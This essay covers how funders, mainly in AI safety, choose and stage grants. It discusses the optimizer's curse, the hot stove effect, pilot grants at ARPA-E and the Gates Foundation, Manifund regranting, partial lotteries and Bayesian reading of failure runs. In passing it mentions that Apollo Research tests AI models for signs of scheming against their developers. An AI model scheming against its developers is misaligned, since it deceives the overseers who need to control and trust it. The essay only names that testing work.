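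*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, an essay of advice to new grantmakers, illustrates this reasoning with numbers. If a grantmaker creates a project worth 10 times the bar and moves $1 million to it from a project worth exactly the bar, the gain is $9 million of value. That is 18 times the $500,000 gained by correctly deciding an application near the bar, whether by getting $1 million to a project worth 1.5 times the bar or by keeping it from one worth half the bar.

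The comparison assumes that the project is worth 10 times the bar, but that estimate is also subject to the optimizer's curse. With a group average of 1 and a weight of 1/2, an estimate of 10 becomes 5.5, and the gain falls from $9 million to $4.5 million. An estimate for a project that doesn't exist yet may deserve even less weight. The funder may also be too fond of its own idea. The essay recommends asking other grantmakers what they know, since their reluctance to fund something can be a warning. That check is weaker for a new project that no other funder has had the chance to consider.

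Coefficient found that creating grantees takes far more work per dollar at the beginning, and warned in its letter that its AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026 as a result. Its recruiters expect a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and say that when a position stays empty, the money usually sits in an account for another year. One critic questioned whether so much investigation was necessary, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions with temporary grantmakers who study applications for a month or two. Coefficient's side replied that nearly all of those grants go to groups that have applied, and that funding applicants takes much less time than planning a new organisation.

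A funder that thinks it has all the answers may also treat its grantees almost like subcontractors, which Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wants to avoid. A funder that backs any proposal above its bar can benefit from ideas it would never have had itself. Students came up with the idea for MATS, for example, and Berger admits that many of Coefficient's most important grantees did not look important at first.

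Coefficient still uses open calls in some areas. Its technical safety team used one in 2025 to expand its giving from $46 million to $157 million. Some teams planned to keep responding to proposals in 2026 while others recruited founders. Coefficient may eventually be able to compare the two approaches, but the results will be hard to interpret if its staff choose the most promising areas for their own projects.

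### What a careful funder never learns

The main objection to stricter selection is that it can raise the success rate while rejecting most of the candidates that would have succeeded. In one of Scannell and Bosley's simulations, one candidate in ten was good, and every candidate had to pass four tests that correlated only weakly (0.3) with the outcome. Of those that passed all four, 48% were good, almost five times the original share. But the process had to screen about 739 candidates for each good one it approved. About 74 of them would have been good, so it rejected about 73 good candidates for each one it approved.

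A funder would see the improved hit rate and might never hear about the 73. A funder that abandons whole areas of research after early failures can also miss what later work there would have found. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones as well. They offered it as another explanation for why organisations seem to dislike risk, since an organisation can give that impression by no longer trying whatever went badly the first time.

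Suppose a funder knows from long experience that 10% of grants in area A are hits. Area B is new, and the funder doesn't know that its true hit rate is 20%. It makes five grants in B and plans to leave if none is a hit. The chance of that is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about a third of funders who follow this plan will abandon the better area. They will go on thinking B is worthless because they will make no more grants there that could prove them wrong.

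Funders that overestimate an area tend to correct the mistake because they keep making grants in it. If B's true hit rate were only 5%, about 23% of funders would get at least one hit from their first five grants and stay, but most of them would discover that B was worse than A as they made more grants. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias against a disappointing option can remain even if a learner only uses it less often. A funder that cuts an area from ten grants a year to two will still be slow to notice if it was wrong.

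Leaving an area may also make it harder to return. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who gains more precise information with each opportunity they accept and loses it when they reject one. A funder that leaves a field for several years may similarly lose the contacts and specialist staff it would need to judge the next proposal.

A funder can reduce the hot stove effect by changing how it interprets early results or how it acts on them. *Cautious Exploitation* draws this distinction for organisations in general. Five failures don't mean the hit rate is zero. Suppose the funder began with evidence about B equivalent to two hits in ten grants. After five failures, it has the equivalent of two hits in 15, or 13%, which is still better than A. The correction for the optimizer's curse is similar, except that here the funder's earlier evidence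 raises the estimate instead of lowering it.

If B's first five grants all fail, the funder could also make five more before leaving. This policy lowers the chance that B produces no hits from 33% to 11%. The second round would waste money if B were worthless, so it makes most sense where grants can be small and a hit would be very valuable. A funder could also set aside a small part of its budget for individual proposals that its normal process would narrowly reject, and record which ones they were.

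A funder can also follow up on the applicants it rejected. This takes little work, because other funders will have backed some of them and their results only need to be looked up. These applicants aren't a random sample of those rejected, since another funder chose to back them. But if their projects do as well as the ones the funder chose, its investigations may not be finding the better proposals, and it should ask whether those investigations are worth the staff time.

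## The case for small first grants and early stopping

A funder can't learn everything it wants to know by investigating a proposal, because some of it depends on research that nobody has done yet. With staged funding, the funder gets some of that information by making a small first grant for part of the project, and it pays the rest only if early results pass a test. Supporters of this approach accept that most speculative projects will fail and try to spend less on each failure.

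### Paying for the right to decide later

Venture capital firms already work this way. Kerr and colleagues describe a venture portfolio as a set of tests, most of which go badly. Investors then put much larger sums into the few companies that do well. Each funding round should settle a specific doubt, such as whether the technology works or whether anyone will buy the product.

In their example, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of producing $10,000. It returns $100 on average, a loss of $10, so nobody should fund it. Now suppose the investor can run a test first. One time in ten the result is good, and the project then has a 10% chance of success and an average profit of $890. Otherwise the investor stops. A one-in-ten chance of an $890 profit is worth $89, so the investor should run the test if it costs less than that.

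Economists call the right to continue or stop a project a "real option." In this example, that right makes a project worth trying when the investor should otherwise reject it, so a funder that adopts staging may back more long shots than before. But the test in the example is unusually good, because every project that would have succeeded passes it.

Kerr and colleagues also compared new US firms that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with firms of the same age, industry and starting size that did not. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed firms had closed, against 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed firms employed 3.6 times as many people as all the venture-backed firms had at the start, while the survivors in the other group employed only two-thirds as many as that whole group had at the start. Staging can't explain the whole difference, because venture investors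 also choose promising firms and help to run them.

### How accurate the pilot has to be

Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of producing $8 million of value, so funding it in full loses $200,000 on average. The funder could instead spend the first $100,000 on a pilot and then decide whether to pay the other $900,000. How much this helps depends heavily on how well the pilot predicts success.

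In a hypothetical group of 100 such projects, 10 would succeed. The pilot passes 90% of the eventual successes and 30% of the eventual failures, so 9 successes and 27 failures continue. The pilots cost $10 million and the 36 continuations cost $32.4 million. The 9 successes produce $72 million, which leaves a net gain of $29.6 million, or $296,000 per project.

Less accurate pilots do much worse.

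| Successes that pass | Failures that pass | Chance of success after a pass | Average gain or loss per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | No pilot | 10% | −$200,000 |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | +$296,000 |
| 50% | 30% | 16% | +$12,000 |
| 90% | 80% | 11% | −$109,000 |

In the third row, the pilot stops half of the projects that would have been hits, and the gain nearly disappears. In the last row, the pilot keeps the hits but also passes most of the failures. Even a project that passes has only an 11.1% chance of success, and the funder needs at least 11.25% to justify spending the remaining $900,000. The funder would therefore do better to reject the project without running the pilot.

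Even with the best of these pilots, 91 of the 100 first grants don't lead to a hit. Funding every project in full would put $90 million into failures. Staging the grants cuts that to about $33 million but loses one hit.

That lost hit matters more as hits become more valuable. If each were worth more than $57.6 million, the funder would do better to pay for every project in full than to stop projects based on even the best pilot in the table. For the pilot that passes only half of the successes, the threshold is about $12.2 million. A hits-based funder that expects hits of that size should therefore continue after a disappointing pilot unless the result makes success extremely unlikely.

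### Grand Challenges Explorations and ARPA-E

The Gates Foundation turned to small first grants after trying large ones. According to Devex's *Gates Foundation changes strategy for global health research*, the foundation's first Grand Challenges programme committed $460 million to 45 long-term projects, about $10 million each. Steve Buchsbaum, then the foundation's deputy director for discovery, said these large commitments had made it harder for the foundation to change course quickly.

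In 2008 the Gates Foundation launched Grand Challenges Explorations, which asked for a two-page application and no preliminary data. First grants were $100,000 for 18 months, and promising projects could apply for up to $1 million more. By spring 2014 the programme had made more than 850 first grants and 51 follow-on grants, about 6% as many, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The first grants cost roughly $85 million and the follow-ons at most $51 million. Giving all 850 projects both grants would have cost up to $935 million.

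Small first grants also let the foundation take more chances when choosing projects. Any one of its outside reviewers could give a "gold award" that secured funding for an idea, and more than a third of the first grants rested on one reviewer's judgement. A foundation might hesitate to commit $10 million on that basis.

The 6% figure is probably lower than the share that eventually continued, because grantees from the latest rounds were still working. The Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges Explorations Round 9 Grants Awarded* (2012) lists 94 first grants and 15 follow-ons. The later round 17 announcement lists 56 first grants and 13 existing grantees with new funding. The follow-on money went to projects from earlier rounds, so these numbers aren't pass rates either. The balance was similar at the program's Canadian counterpart, Grand Challenges Canada, where Devex's *Innovative financing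 for health* counts 593 "proof-of-concept" projects and 38 in the "transition-to-scale" category.

None of these counts shows whether the foundation stopped the right projects. To find out, it would have to follow the ones it dropped, or keep funding a few that had failed the test and see how they did.

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology, starts with much larger awards, averaging $2.3 million. Its staff agree on technical milestones with each research team and review progress every quarter. They rate a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, a manager can quickly end a project that isn't making progress.

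ARPA-E's managers rarely stopped projects early in the agency's first years. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, part of a 2017 assessment by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, found that only 25 of 440 completed projects (about 6%) had ended early. About 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter, so most of those in serious trouble were allowed to continue.

Part of the difference may be that an Explorations grant ends after 18 months unless the grantee applies for more money and wins it, whereas ARPA-E's projects continue unless a manager decides to stop them. Kerr and colleagues explain that stopping a project is hard in large organisations because managers worry about their careers, more money is usually available, and early results are often ambiguous enough for supporters to explain away. A funder that finds it hard to stop projects would be safer with grants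 that end by default.

ARPA-E's managers may also have had good reasons to wait. A project rated red had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter, and some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row and ran to the end. A rule that ended every project after two red quarters would have stopped those projects. Some setbacks are unrelated to the quality of the idea, and the National Academies give the example of a lead researcher who falls ill for a short time.

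Managers changed projects far more often than they ended them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the average project gained $200,000 and half a year. Using the agency's internal data, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that managers made changes more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term outputs, such as papers and patents, than projects that ended up a similar size. This fits with managers cutting the weaker projects, but the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work. The data can't show how much value the managers' decisions added because there was no comparison group of projects they left alone.

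### When the next grant comes from someone else

A pilot has little value if nobody will pay for the next stage. Kerr and colleagues use the term "financing risk" for the chance that a sound project runs out of money because investors have lost interest in its field. In the example with the best pilot, the gain falls from $296,000 to about $217,000 if one in five of the projects that pass can't get further funding. The pilots lose money if fewer than about one in four of those projects can get it.

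Investors can protect a project by giving it more money at each stage, but then they save less if they stop it. ARPA-E instead sets aside the full cost of a project at the start, because Congress could cut the agency's budget to zero in any year, and keeps the power to end the project. A private funder could do the same by reserving the second payment when it makes the first grant.

Small AI safety funders often rely on other funders for the second stage of funding. In October 2023 one of Manifund's regrantors paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, which freed him from applying for jobs. About a year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, was running part-time on $35,000 a year when Manifund's regrantors gave it $38,000. It now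 has five full-time staff and funding from Coefficient Giving and others.

These were small first grants, but Manifund did not promise a second payment or set a test for one. Recipients had to persuade new funders instead. That can be useful because a new funder has no earlier decision to defend, which is partly why venture firms bring in outside investors at each round. But Manifund chose these cases to raise money for its programme, so they don't show how many promising projects failed to find further funding.

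Larger AI safety grants can be paid in more formal stages. Coefficient, for example, attached conditions to part of its grant to Resolution. These conditions keep Coefficient from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use, but they don't test whether Resolution's research is working.

Manifund's plan for 2026 applies staging to the grantmakers themselves. Regrantors would start with about $100,000 each, and those making "exciting grants" would get more. A regrantor could get more long before anyone knew how the grants had turned out, so the extra money would depend partly on whether Manifund liked the regrantor's choices.

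### Theory, field-building and other weak signals

The argument for staging is weakest where early results are poor predictors of later ones. Kerr and colleagues give the example of renewable energy production, where a company may need to build a large plant to show that its technology works at a reasonable cost. Venture investors learned this from expensive failures in biofuels and solar power, and largely moved to energy software and efficiency. A funder that insists on cheap early tests may come to favour projects that suit the tests over more important ones.

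ARPA-E's methods also suit some kinds of research better than others. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues say the agency's model fits research with a practical mission, on technologies that are starting to improve rapidly. After six months, an engineer working on a battery can measure how much energy it stores, while a theorist trying to define what it would mean for an AI system to be honest may have no comparable measurement.

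Many theorists whose work will lead nowhere could still write a good progress report. A funder that judged the pilot by the report might pass 90% of the projects that would succeed and 80% of those that would fail, the combination that lost $109,000 in the example. If it required a published theorem, it would stop more of the failures but also reject ideas that needed longer to develop.

Field-building programmes such as MATS have a similar problem, because their main results are participants' later careers. A pilot can show that a training programme has no suitable applicants or that its mentors don't turn up, but is much less able to distinguish a decent programme from one that will transform the field.

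One reply is that the first grant should test whether a team is learning rather than whether it gets results. ARPA-E's staff do something like this. When a team misses a milestone, they try to find out what it learned and why it fell short. They may lower, postpone or drop a target that was too ambitious, and they may make later targets harder if the team met an earlier one easily.

This works best when the funder and the researcher choose a question whose answer would change the funding decision. For the work on honesty, they might ask whether the proposed definition survives an outside mathematician's three-month search for a counterexample. If the definition fails at once and seems beyond repair, the funder should stop the project even though the researcher has done the pilot well, and might back the same person's next idea. Researchers would then have less reason to hide bad news, though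 fear of losing the rest of the money may still make them cautious about what they propose.

"Learning" can also become an excuse, since almost any project teaches its researchers something. But funders still need some freedom to accept a change of plan. Manifund's first grant to Neuronpedia supported an idea for a game, which the project later abandoned for its research tools. A test of progress on the game would have counted against Neuronpedia, even though what its founder had learned might have supported the change.

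The California Healthcare Foundation's Health Innovation Fund invests in companies that could serve 100,000 Californians or save the state's health system $25 million a year. It first agrees on that goal with each company, then sets milestones and pays for an independent evaluation. It usually starts with a small investment and adds more if the company shows signs of success. The milestones can change as the company learns, but the evaluator can still check whether the company is getting closer to the original goal.

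Some projects need a longer first stage. If it took $300,000 instead of $100,000 to get a test that passed 90% of successes and 30% of failures, the average gain in the worked example would fall from $296,000 to $168,000. That is still far better than the $109,000 loss from the cheap pilot that let most failures through. The first stage could cost up to about $560,000 before the gain disappeared. A theorist might therefore get two years of funding before a review instead of six months, although a funder that thinks time is short may not want to wait. If even a long first stage couldn't separate the likely successes from the failures, the funder should decide on the whole grant at the start and spare everyone a second application.

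## The case for spreading money more widely

A funder may find that it can't predict which projects will become hits, either by investigating them closely or by looking at early results. It could then stop trying to pick hits and fund more attempts instead, by making more grants, letting more people choose them and spending less on each decision.

### Backing every credible startup

The boldest version of this argument comes from venture capital. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019), Abe Othman of AngelList, an online platform for investing in startups, analysed thousands of deals made there. He concluded that seed-stage investors, who back the youngest companies, would increase their expected return by investing in every credible deal.

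The argument depends on how quickly large returns become rare. Othman described the returns on successful investments with a power law, whose tail exponent, α, sets this rate. Each time the return doubles, the number of investments that reach it falls by a factor of 2^(α−1). The table shows how the average return depends on α.

| Tail exponent | Investments that reach twice the return | Value added by each doubling, compared with the one before | Average return |
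|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 57% as many | 1.15 times | no limit |
| 2 | 50% as many | the same | no limit |
| 2.3 | 41% as many | 0.81 times | finite |

When the average return has no limit, larger portfolios tend to earn more per dollar. With an exponent of 1.8, ten times as many randomly chosen investments typically return about 18 times as much money. A selective investor will eventually miss a winner large enough to outweigh all the losses avoided. In a 2019 Kauffman Fellows interview, *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList*, Othman said that this holds whether 10% or 90% of the deals lose money.

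The case is much weaker when the exponent is above 2. In *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, Othman (2020) estimated an exponent of about 2.3 from 1,808 investments in startups that were young but not all at the seed stage. After fees, investing equally in all of them beat 74% of simulated managers who each picked ten at random.

This result is weaker evidence for spreading money than it seems, because the simulated managers had no skill. They picked from the pool at random, so their average return before fees must equal the pool's. Most did worse only because a few happened to pick an enormous winner. Making more grants of the same quality with the same money would then give a funder steadier results but no higher expected return.

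The share of losers also matters when the exponent is above 2. With an exponent of 2.3, winners return 4.3 times their cost on average, if every winner at least breaks even. If all the other investments return nothing, a pool with 50% winners returns 2.2 times its cost, while a pool with 20% winners loses money. A research funder can't easily tell whether the exponent for its own grants is above or below 2, because it would have to value every result and a few hits would dominate the estimate.

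Othman's more practical evidence comes from simulations of ten years of seed investing, in which backing everything beat 90 to 95% of investors, even when they had some skill. Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, found a similar pattern in the real portfolios of more than 10,000 AngelList investors, where the median annual return rose by 0.09 percentage points for each extra company held. But people with large portfolios may also have more experience or better access to deals. AngelList also had an interest in the conclusion, because it offered a fund that invested broadly across its startups.

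Later results are encouraging, but most of the returns are unrealized. AngelList calculates that $1 put into every venture fund on its platform would have grown to $2.08 after fees by the end of 2025, of which investors would have received only 19 cents in cash.

Research funders also have more to gain from picking well than investors do. *Are "Consensus" Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025) found that the most expensive seed investments did only slightly better than the rest. Investors may have been good at spotting promising companies but lost most of the benefit by paying more for them. A grantmaker usually pays what the work costs, however promising it looks, so it keeps that benefit.

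Othman admitted in the interview that his report had in effect defined "credible" deals as past winners on AngelList, which doesn't help investors choose new ones. He suggested asking whether a company could plausibly reach its next round of funding, but said this was very hard to judge when a startup was two people with some slides and six months of part-time work. The deals in his data had also already been screened, because somebody had set up a fund to invest in each one. A research funder could copy that test by backing any project that one well-informed person was willing to support from a limited budget.

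### How regranting works

Regranting does roughly this. At Manifund, donors give to the whole programme or to a particular regrantor, and Manifund asks them for an extra 5% towards its running costs. It looks for regrantors with good taste, time to spare and contact with promising projects, and gives each a budget. The regrantors find projects and decide which to fund. Manifund then gives more money to those it thinks are choosing well.

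In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, or about $154,000 each. Manifund would like $5 million for 2026. It would give 15 proven regrantors starting budgets of $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each, leaving about $1 million.

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. By then, the professional has already funded the best projects they know, while a part-time grantmaker may know of two or three that no foundation has heard of. AI consciousness researcher Rob Long wasn't sure he should even ask for a desk and access to AI models. An open call might never have reached him, but a regrantor who knew his work could offer to pay for his time.

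But more judges will find more projects only if they look in different places, and Manifund's regrantors sometimes look in the same ones. Four of them funded Timaeus together. Three gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming against their developers, after larger funders had already put in $2 million. Manifund says the earlier funding makes the Apollo grant less exciting than some of its others.

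### Finding out who chooses well

Two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, each appear in three of the six entries on Manifund's list of its best grants. They may have excellent judgement, but they may also have made more grants than other people or joined in grants that somebody else found. Readers can't tell from the list because it leaves out their failures.

Even with a complete record, a funder could learn little about a regrantor from a few grants. Suppose half of a funder's regrantors find hits with 5% of their grants and the other half with 10%. After ten grants each, 40% of the weaker group and 65% of the stronger group will have at least one hit. If the funder gives everyone with a hit the same top-up, 62% of the extra money will go to the stronger group, compared with 50% if it had chosen at random. The funder would need to see around 80 grants from each regrantor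 to put about four in five of them in the right group.

Few regrantors with $154,000 a year will ever make 80 grants. A funder could learn faster from measures that vary from grant to grant, such as whether the regrantor's predictions came true or whether anyone used the work. Those measures might not identify the person who finds the rare hit. Until the funder has better evidence, it has good reason to keep top-ups modest and continue funding people whose first few grants failed.

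### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, and a random draw decides among some or all of the rest. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, trace the recent adoption of these lotteries to the Health Research Council of New Zealand, which began using them in 2013. The Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019 and the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, in 2022.

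New Zealand's method, the simpler of the two, gives every proposal above a quality threshold the same chance of funding. The Swiss method uses more of the reviewers' information. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality and a range of uncertainty around it. If there is money for 100 grants, the estimate for the proposal ranked 100th becomes the funding line. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range lies above the line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and draws lots among the others.

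These designs differ widely in the share of applicants who enter the lottery. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss method to 353 proposals from 2020, only about 13 entered the draw. At the British Academy, around 60% of applicants do. The British Academy (2025) made 212 awards from 1,200 applications in that year's round, so if 60% passed the threshold, each applicant in the draw had about a 29% chance of an award.

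The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports early results from the Academy's trial, which covers grants of up to £10,000. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, and the backgrounds of applicants and winners became more diverse.

| Researchers' background | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
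|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |

Most of the change in awards seems to come from who applied, since the two shares rose by about the same amount. The lottery may have encouraged people who expected ordinary reviewers to turn them down. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) adds that rejected applicants were more accepting of the result. But in a UK trial that used a lottery to distribute money for improving research culture, some participants worried that the lottery was unfair, too blunt or a threat to quality (Davies and Ingram, *Sceptics and champions*, 2025).

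None of this shows whether the lottery picked better or worse research. The Academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to judge the results of grants that last up to two years.

### What random choice costs

Wildeford feared that a hits-based funder with poor judgement would end up giving at random. Supporters of lotteries reply that choosing randomly among good proposals may lose very little.

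Goldberg and colleagues proved that if a funder knows the probabilities that connect review scores with quality, no lottery has a higher expected value than the best fixed choice. They think a lottery is more useful to a funder that can't assign these probabilities and wants to protect itself against the worst case. Otherwise, the case for a lottery depends on whether it saves money or is fairer.

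How much it loses depends on the size of the draw and the accuracy of the scores. Suppose a funder can support 20 of every 100 proposals, and that quality and scores both follow bell curves. The table shows the average quality of the funded projects, in standard deviations above the average proposal.

| How the funder chooses 20 of 100 | Weak scores (correlation with quality 0.2) | Good scores (correlation 0.6) |
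|---|---|---|
| Takes the top 20 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Draws from the top 25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Draws from the top 60 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Draws from all 100 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing by lottery among the top 25 proposals gives up about a tenth of the benefit of reviewing, while choosing among the top 60 gives up more than half. If review scores predict success only weakly, the loss is small because reviewing has little benefit in the first place.

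The savings can make up for this. Suppose a funder has $1.1 million and 60 proposals that have passed a quick check. Each grant costs $40,000 and each close investigation costs $5,000. The funder could investigate all 60 and fund the 20 that look best, or skip the investigations and fund 27 at random. If 5% of the 60 would be hits, the 20 chosen by investigation need a hit rate of about 6.8% to match the random draw. A good investigator might well manage that, but many funders have never checked whether their own investigations do.

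The evidence from real decisions is mixed. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a case in which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute used extra money to fund 165 grants that its ranking would normally have rejected. Those grants had about as much citation impact per dollar as 458 grants that had met the usual standard. But when Wang studied 10,625 papers rejected by an AI conference, the ones with the highest average scores later got more citations than a random draw would have. That draw included the weakest papers, which a partial lottery would have removed.

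Lotteries also create a new kind of arbitrary result for proposals near a cutoff for entering the draw. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) used data from two AI conferences and found that changing one reviewer's score by one point could move a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They propose giving better proposals better odds. In their example, four candidates compete for two places, and their chances from weakest to strongest are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

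### Harm, supervision and the supply of projects

Spreading money widely makes it easier to fund something harmful. Suppose 13 regrantors all consider a harmful project, and each independently has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one funds it is 49%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Regranting can find unusual hits for the same reason, since a strange but excellent project also needs only one supporter.

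A funder can keep most of that advantage by letting one person approve a project and any colleague request a review for possible harm. In a lottery, reviewers would have to check for harm before the draw. A funder that backs every credible project needs to define "credible" to cover the damage a project could do as well as its chance of success.

Each grant also has some fixed costs. If payment and reporting cost $1,000, that adds 2% to a $50,000 grant and 14% to a $7,000 one. Lotteries can also shift work onto applicants. The British Academy's 2025 round had almost 1,000 unsuccessful applications, and each took time to write even if reviewers spent less time reading it.

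When a funder makes many small grants, nobody is likely to follow each project closely. That may not matter much when a grant pays for a few weeks of a researcher's time, but regrantors also tend to fund people they know. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. They may understand the research unusually well, but they could also have to decide whether to fund a group that tests their employer's products. A funder can require regrantors to declare these connections and check a random sample of grants afterwards, which costs far less than supervising every grant.

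The supply of good projects may be a tighter limit. The British Academy had plenty, since about 60% of applicants kept passing its threshold even as the number of applicants grew. Manifund says good opportunities in AI safety are scarce, and hopes regrantors will help start new ones. Before spreading its money more widely, a funder could count the proposals it rejected only because its budget ran out. If there were hardly any, most of the extra grants would go to projects it had already judged not worth funding.

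## What a run of failures says about a portfolio

A funder whose grants have mostly failed needs to know whether it was unlucky or whether its grants are worse than it thought. Suppose it expected 10% of them to be hits, and the first 20 produced none. If the true hit rate is 10%, each grant has a 90% chance of failing, so the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the true rate is only 2%, the chance is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. Twenty straight failures are therefore about 5.5 times as likely at a 2% hit rate as at 10%.

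The probability that the true rate is 2% depends on both that ratio and what the funder believed before. A funder that initially thought 10% was four times as likely as 2% should now give 2% a probability of 58%.

The next table shows how likely other results are at each rate.

| Hits in 20 grants | If the true rate is 10% | If the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 67% |
| One | 27% | 27% |
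| Two | 29% | 5% |
| Three or more | 32% | Under 1% |

One hit in 20 grants is equally likely at either rate, so a single hit cancels the evidence from about 19 failures. A funder that gives up after 19 failures is therefore acting on evidence that a hit on the next grant would have canceled.

These figures assume that each grant succeeds or fails independently. If the 20 grants instead fell into four groups of five, with each group relying on one idea and succeeding or failing together, the funder would have made only four independent bets. The chance of no hits at a true rate of 10% would then be 0.9⁴, or 66%.

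### How much to change a starting belief

Few funders have only two possible hit rates in mind. A beta distribution is a way to describe a belief about every rate from 0 to 100%. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and gives each rate *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). In practice, the funder can treat *a* as a number of past hits and *b* as a number of past failures. When new results arrive, it adds them to the old ones:

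new estimate = (*a* + new hits) / (*a* + *b* + new grants)

Beta(1, 9) and Beta(5, 45) both start with an average of 10%, but the first is a weak belief, equivalent to having seen ten grants, while the second is equivalent to having seen 50.

| Hits in 20 new grants | Estimate from Beta(1, 9) | Estimate from Beta(5, 45) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| One | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Two | 10% | 10% |

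This difference can change what the funder should do. If a hit is worth 20 times the cost of a grant, the funder breaks even at a hit rate of 5%. After 20 failures, the funder with the weak belief should think that more grants on the same criteria are no longer worth making, while the funder with the firm belief should carry on.

The firm belief needs justification, such as the results of about 50 similar grants. Few funders of speculative research have that kind of record, so the weak belief will usually be more honest. The funder should write down both numbers before the results come in, so that it can't later claim to have been very confident at the start.

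### How many grants it takes

A funder may want to test its hit rate without relying on a starting belief. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, gives a formula that factories can use to check their rate of defective products. It works equally well for hits:

number of grants = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

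Here *p*₀ is the rate the funder expected and *p*₁ is the lower rate it wants to detect. The value 1.645 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is *p*₀ (in a one-sided test), and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of detecting a fall to *p*₁.

Telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one takes about 183 grants, or 203 with a correction that NIST also describes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made 88 grants in 2025, would need a little over two years to make that many. The Long-Term Future Fund made 20 that year and would have needed at least nine years. Telling 2% from 10% takes about 58 grants, or 71 with the correction.

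A small funder can't wait nine years to make each decision. It also has no particular reason to accept a 20% chance of missing a real problem but only a 5% chance of a false alarm, since bad criteria may do more harm than an unnecessary change. It can use the beta calculation to act on weaker evidence, as long as it takes into account how weak that evidence is.

### Hits that nobody can see yet

Funders also have to wait for results. Suppose 10% of grants eventually become hits, but only 40% of those hits are visible after two years. Each grant then has a 4% chance of being a visible hit by then, and the chance of seeing none among 20 grants is 0.96²⁰, or 44%.

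| Share of hits already visible | Chance of seeing none in 20 at a true rate of 10% | At a true rate of 2% | How strongly this favours 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 92% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 40% | 44% | 85% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 80% | 19% | 72% | 3.8 to 1 |
| 100% | 12% | 67% | 5.5 to 1 |

If only 40% of eventual successes are visible so far, the funder that started from Beta(1, 9) should lower its estimate of the success rate to 5.7%, not 3.3%. If it breaks even at 5%, ignoring the delay would lead it to abandon criteria that still looked worthwhile.

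The 40% is only an assumption, but there is good evidence that unusual research takes longer to pay off. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers gain recognition late. According to their article for the economic policy website VoxEU, they tracked more than a million papers published in 2001. They scored a paper as more novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and if those journals were very different from each other. The most novel 1% in each field were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited based on fewer than three years of citations, but more likely from the fourth year. Over 14 years, their odds of being in the most cited 1% were 40% higher. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a clear advantage.

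Citations are a poor measure of a grant's value, and some AI safety work may prove useful sooner than a typical paper. Still, a funder that reviews every grant after two years will tend to undervalue its most original projects. It should compare grants of the same age, because a fast-growing portfolio will always contain many that are too young to judge.

### The hit rate and the value of a hit

A funder could raise its hit rate and still lose value, even if it measured that rate perfectly. If it switches from projects with a 10% chance of being worth 100 to projects with a 40% chance of being worth 10, the average value of its grants falls from 10 to 4.

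A funder using the worse of two strategies might not notice the loss. If two funders made 20 grants each, one with each strategy, the funder with the worse strategy would do better about 16% of the time, mostly because the other had no hits.

Average value is harder to measure when hits are rarer and larger. Suppose 1% of grants are worth 2,000 each and the rest are worth nothing, so the true average is 20. A funder that makes 20 grants has an 82% chance of getting no hits, which gives a measured average of zero. One hit gives a measured average of 100, and more hits give a higher one, so no possible result is close to the true average.

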